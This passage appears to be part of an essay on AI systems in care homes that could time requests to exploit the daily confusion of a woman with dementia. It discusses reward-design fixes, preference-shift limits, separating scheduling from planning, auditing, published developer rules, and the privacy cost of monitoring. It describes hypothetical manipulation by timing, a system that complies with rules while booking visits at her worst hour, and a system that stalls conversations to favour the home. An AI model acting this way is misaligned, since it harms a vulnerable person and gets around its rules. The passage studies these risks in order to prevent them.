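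Suppose the woman's state of mind is the delicate part. If the system crowds her afternoon with deliveries and new carers, its training reward is calculated as if her afternoon had been quiet, so it gains nothing by agitating her. But this wouldn't stop it from choosing six o'clock, because her dementia makes her confused at that hour whatever the system does, and it can still observe and use that confusion.

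Extending the idea to treat the finding about her capacity as delicate might deal with timing too. If the default is an assessment at nine in the morning, the earlier formula uses her chance of failing at nine, whatever the actual time of the assessment. Every appointment is then worth 6.2, so the system no longer gains by waiting until evening. But it gains nothing from choosing the morning either, and a small saving on carers could still lead it to choose six o'clock.

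This approach has other problems. Somebody must choose the default, and the system needs a good model of what would have happened under it, because experiments generally can't reveal such effects over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues also assume that the delicate part is robust against accidental side effects. That may not hold for a woman with dementia, because a delivery could upset her for hours even if nobody meant it to.

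A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would limit how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences relative to a baseline, such as minimal intervention. That limit might catch a system that wears her down over several weeks. It would probably miss the five o'clock request, because her preferences would have shifted by then even under the baseline.

A more direct option is to separate scheduling from planning. One program would schedule serious conversations using only a record of how well she understands and explains things at different times. It would have no access to her answers or to the result the rest of the system preferred, and its developers would reward it only for her understanding. It could still choose badly if another program supplied misleading records, so the separation would also need auditing.

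### Developers' published rules

Anthropic tells its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, not to use persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases. It adds that if a model would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. An October 2025 revision added guidance on users who show possible signs of delusions or mania.

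These rules would plausibly cover a request timed for when the person is likely to agree. The point about disclosure is a particularly good test, since few people would accept "I'm asking now because you usually refuse in the morning" as a reason. But the rules mainly concern how a model talks to someone and persuades her. A model that only booked the social worker's visit for half past six might appear to comply with all of them, so a developer of household systems would need to add a rule about scheduling.

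Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose more detailed rules in *Situating Vulnerability*. They argue that chatbots should respond to a user's situation instead of permanently assigning her to a vulnerable group. When her ability to decide is under strain, they want the system to keep the alternatives visible and never treat her agreement as authorisation. Taken literally, the second rule would leave her unable to agree to anything, but it works well if she can authorise the decision by confirming it later. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't reliably do everything their framework requires.

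### Harm from delay

All these safeguards delay decisions, and delay can do serious harm. P thought his compulsory treatment always started too late. A woman who falls every week may break her hip while everyone waits for a morning when she is better able to decide.

An AI system should weigh the harm of waiting against the benefit. For most people whose capacity follows a daily pattern, the wait is less than a day, and the rule for emergencies covers any danger in the meantime. If a resident's condition is unlikely to improve, those deciding for her should openly make a best-interests decision and take her morning refusals into account. Delays also need auditing, because a system that favoured the care home could keep postponing a conversation about whether she may leave.

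### The privacy cost of finding good hours

Finding someone's best hours seems to require monitoring her. Cameras, microphones and a record of every confused sentence would be a heavy intrusion for a woman who only wants a conversation at the right time, and the data would also reveal her worst hours.

Much of this monitoring is unnecessary. The woman, her daughter and her carers may already know that mornings are best, and a few conversations at different hours can show whether they are right. A household could also avoid serious subjects after mid-afternoon without measuring anything. If someone is sharpest in the evening, that rule would suit her poorly, but she or her family could change it.

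If a system does have to detect her state, Xu and colleagues' guardrails are a good starting point. Under them, the system would infer no more than it needs, let each judgement expire, allow the user to dispute it, and favour reversible measures. Letting judgements expire conflicts with the best-time rule, because nobody can find a daily pattern in judgements that are deleted the same evening. A compromise would be to collect records for two or three weeks, with her permission, and then delete everything except a line in her care plan such as "clearest before noon". She could read and correct that line, and her family could repeat the process if she seemed to change.

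Auditing the system requires much less information about her. For the basic comparison, an auditor needs the times and subjects of the system's requests and the reasons it gave for their timing. These are mostly records of what the system did, so the audit doesn't require a camera in her bedroom.
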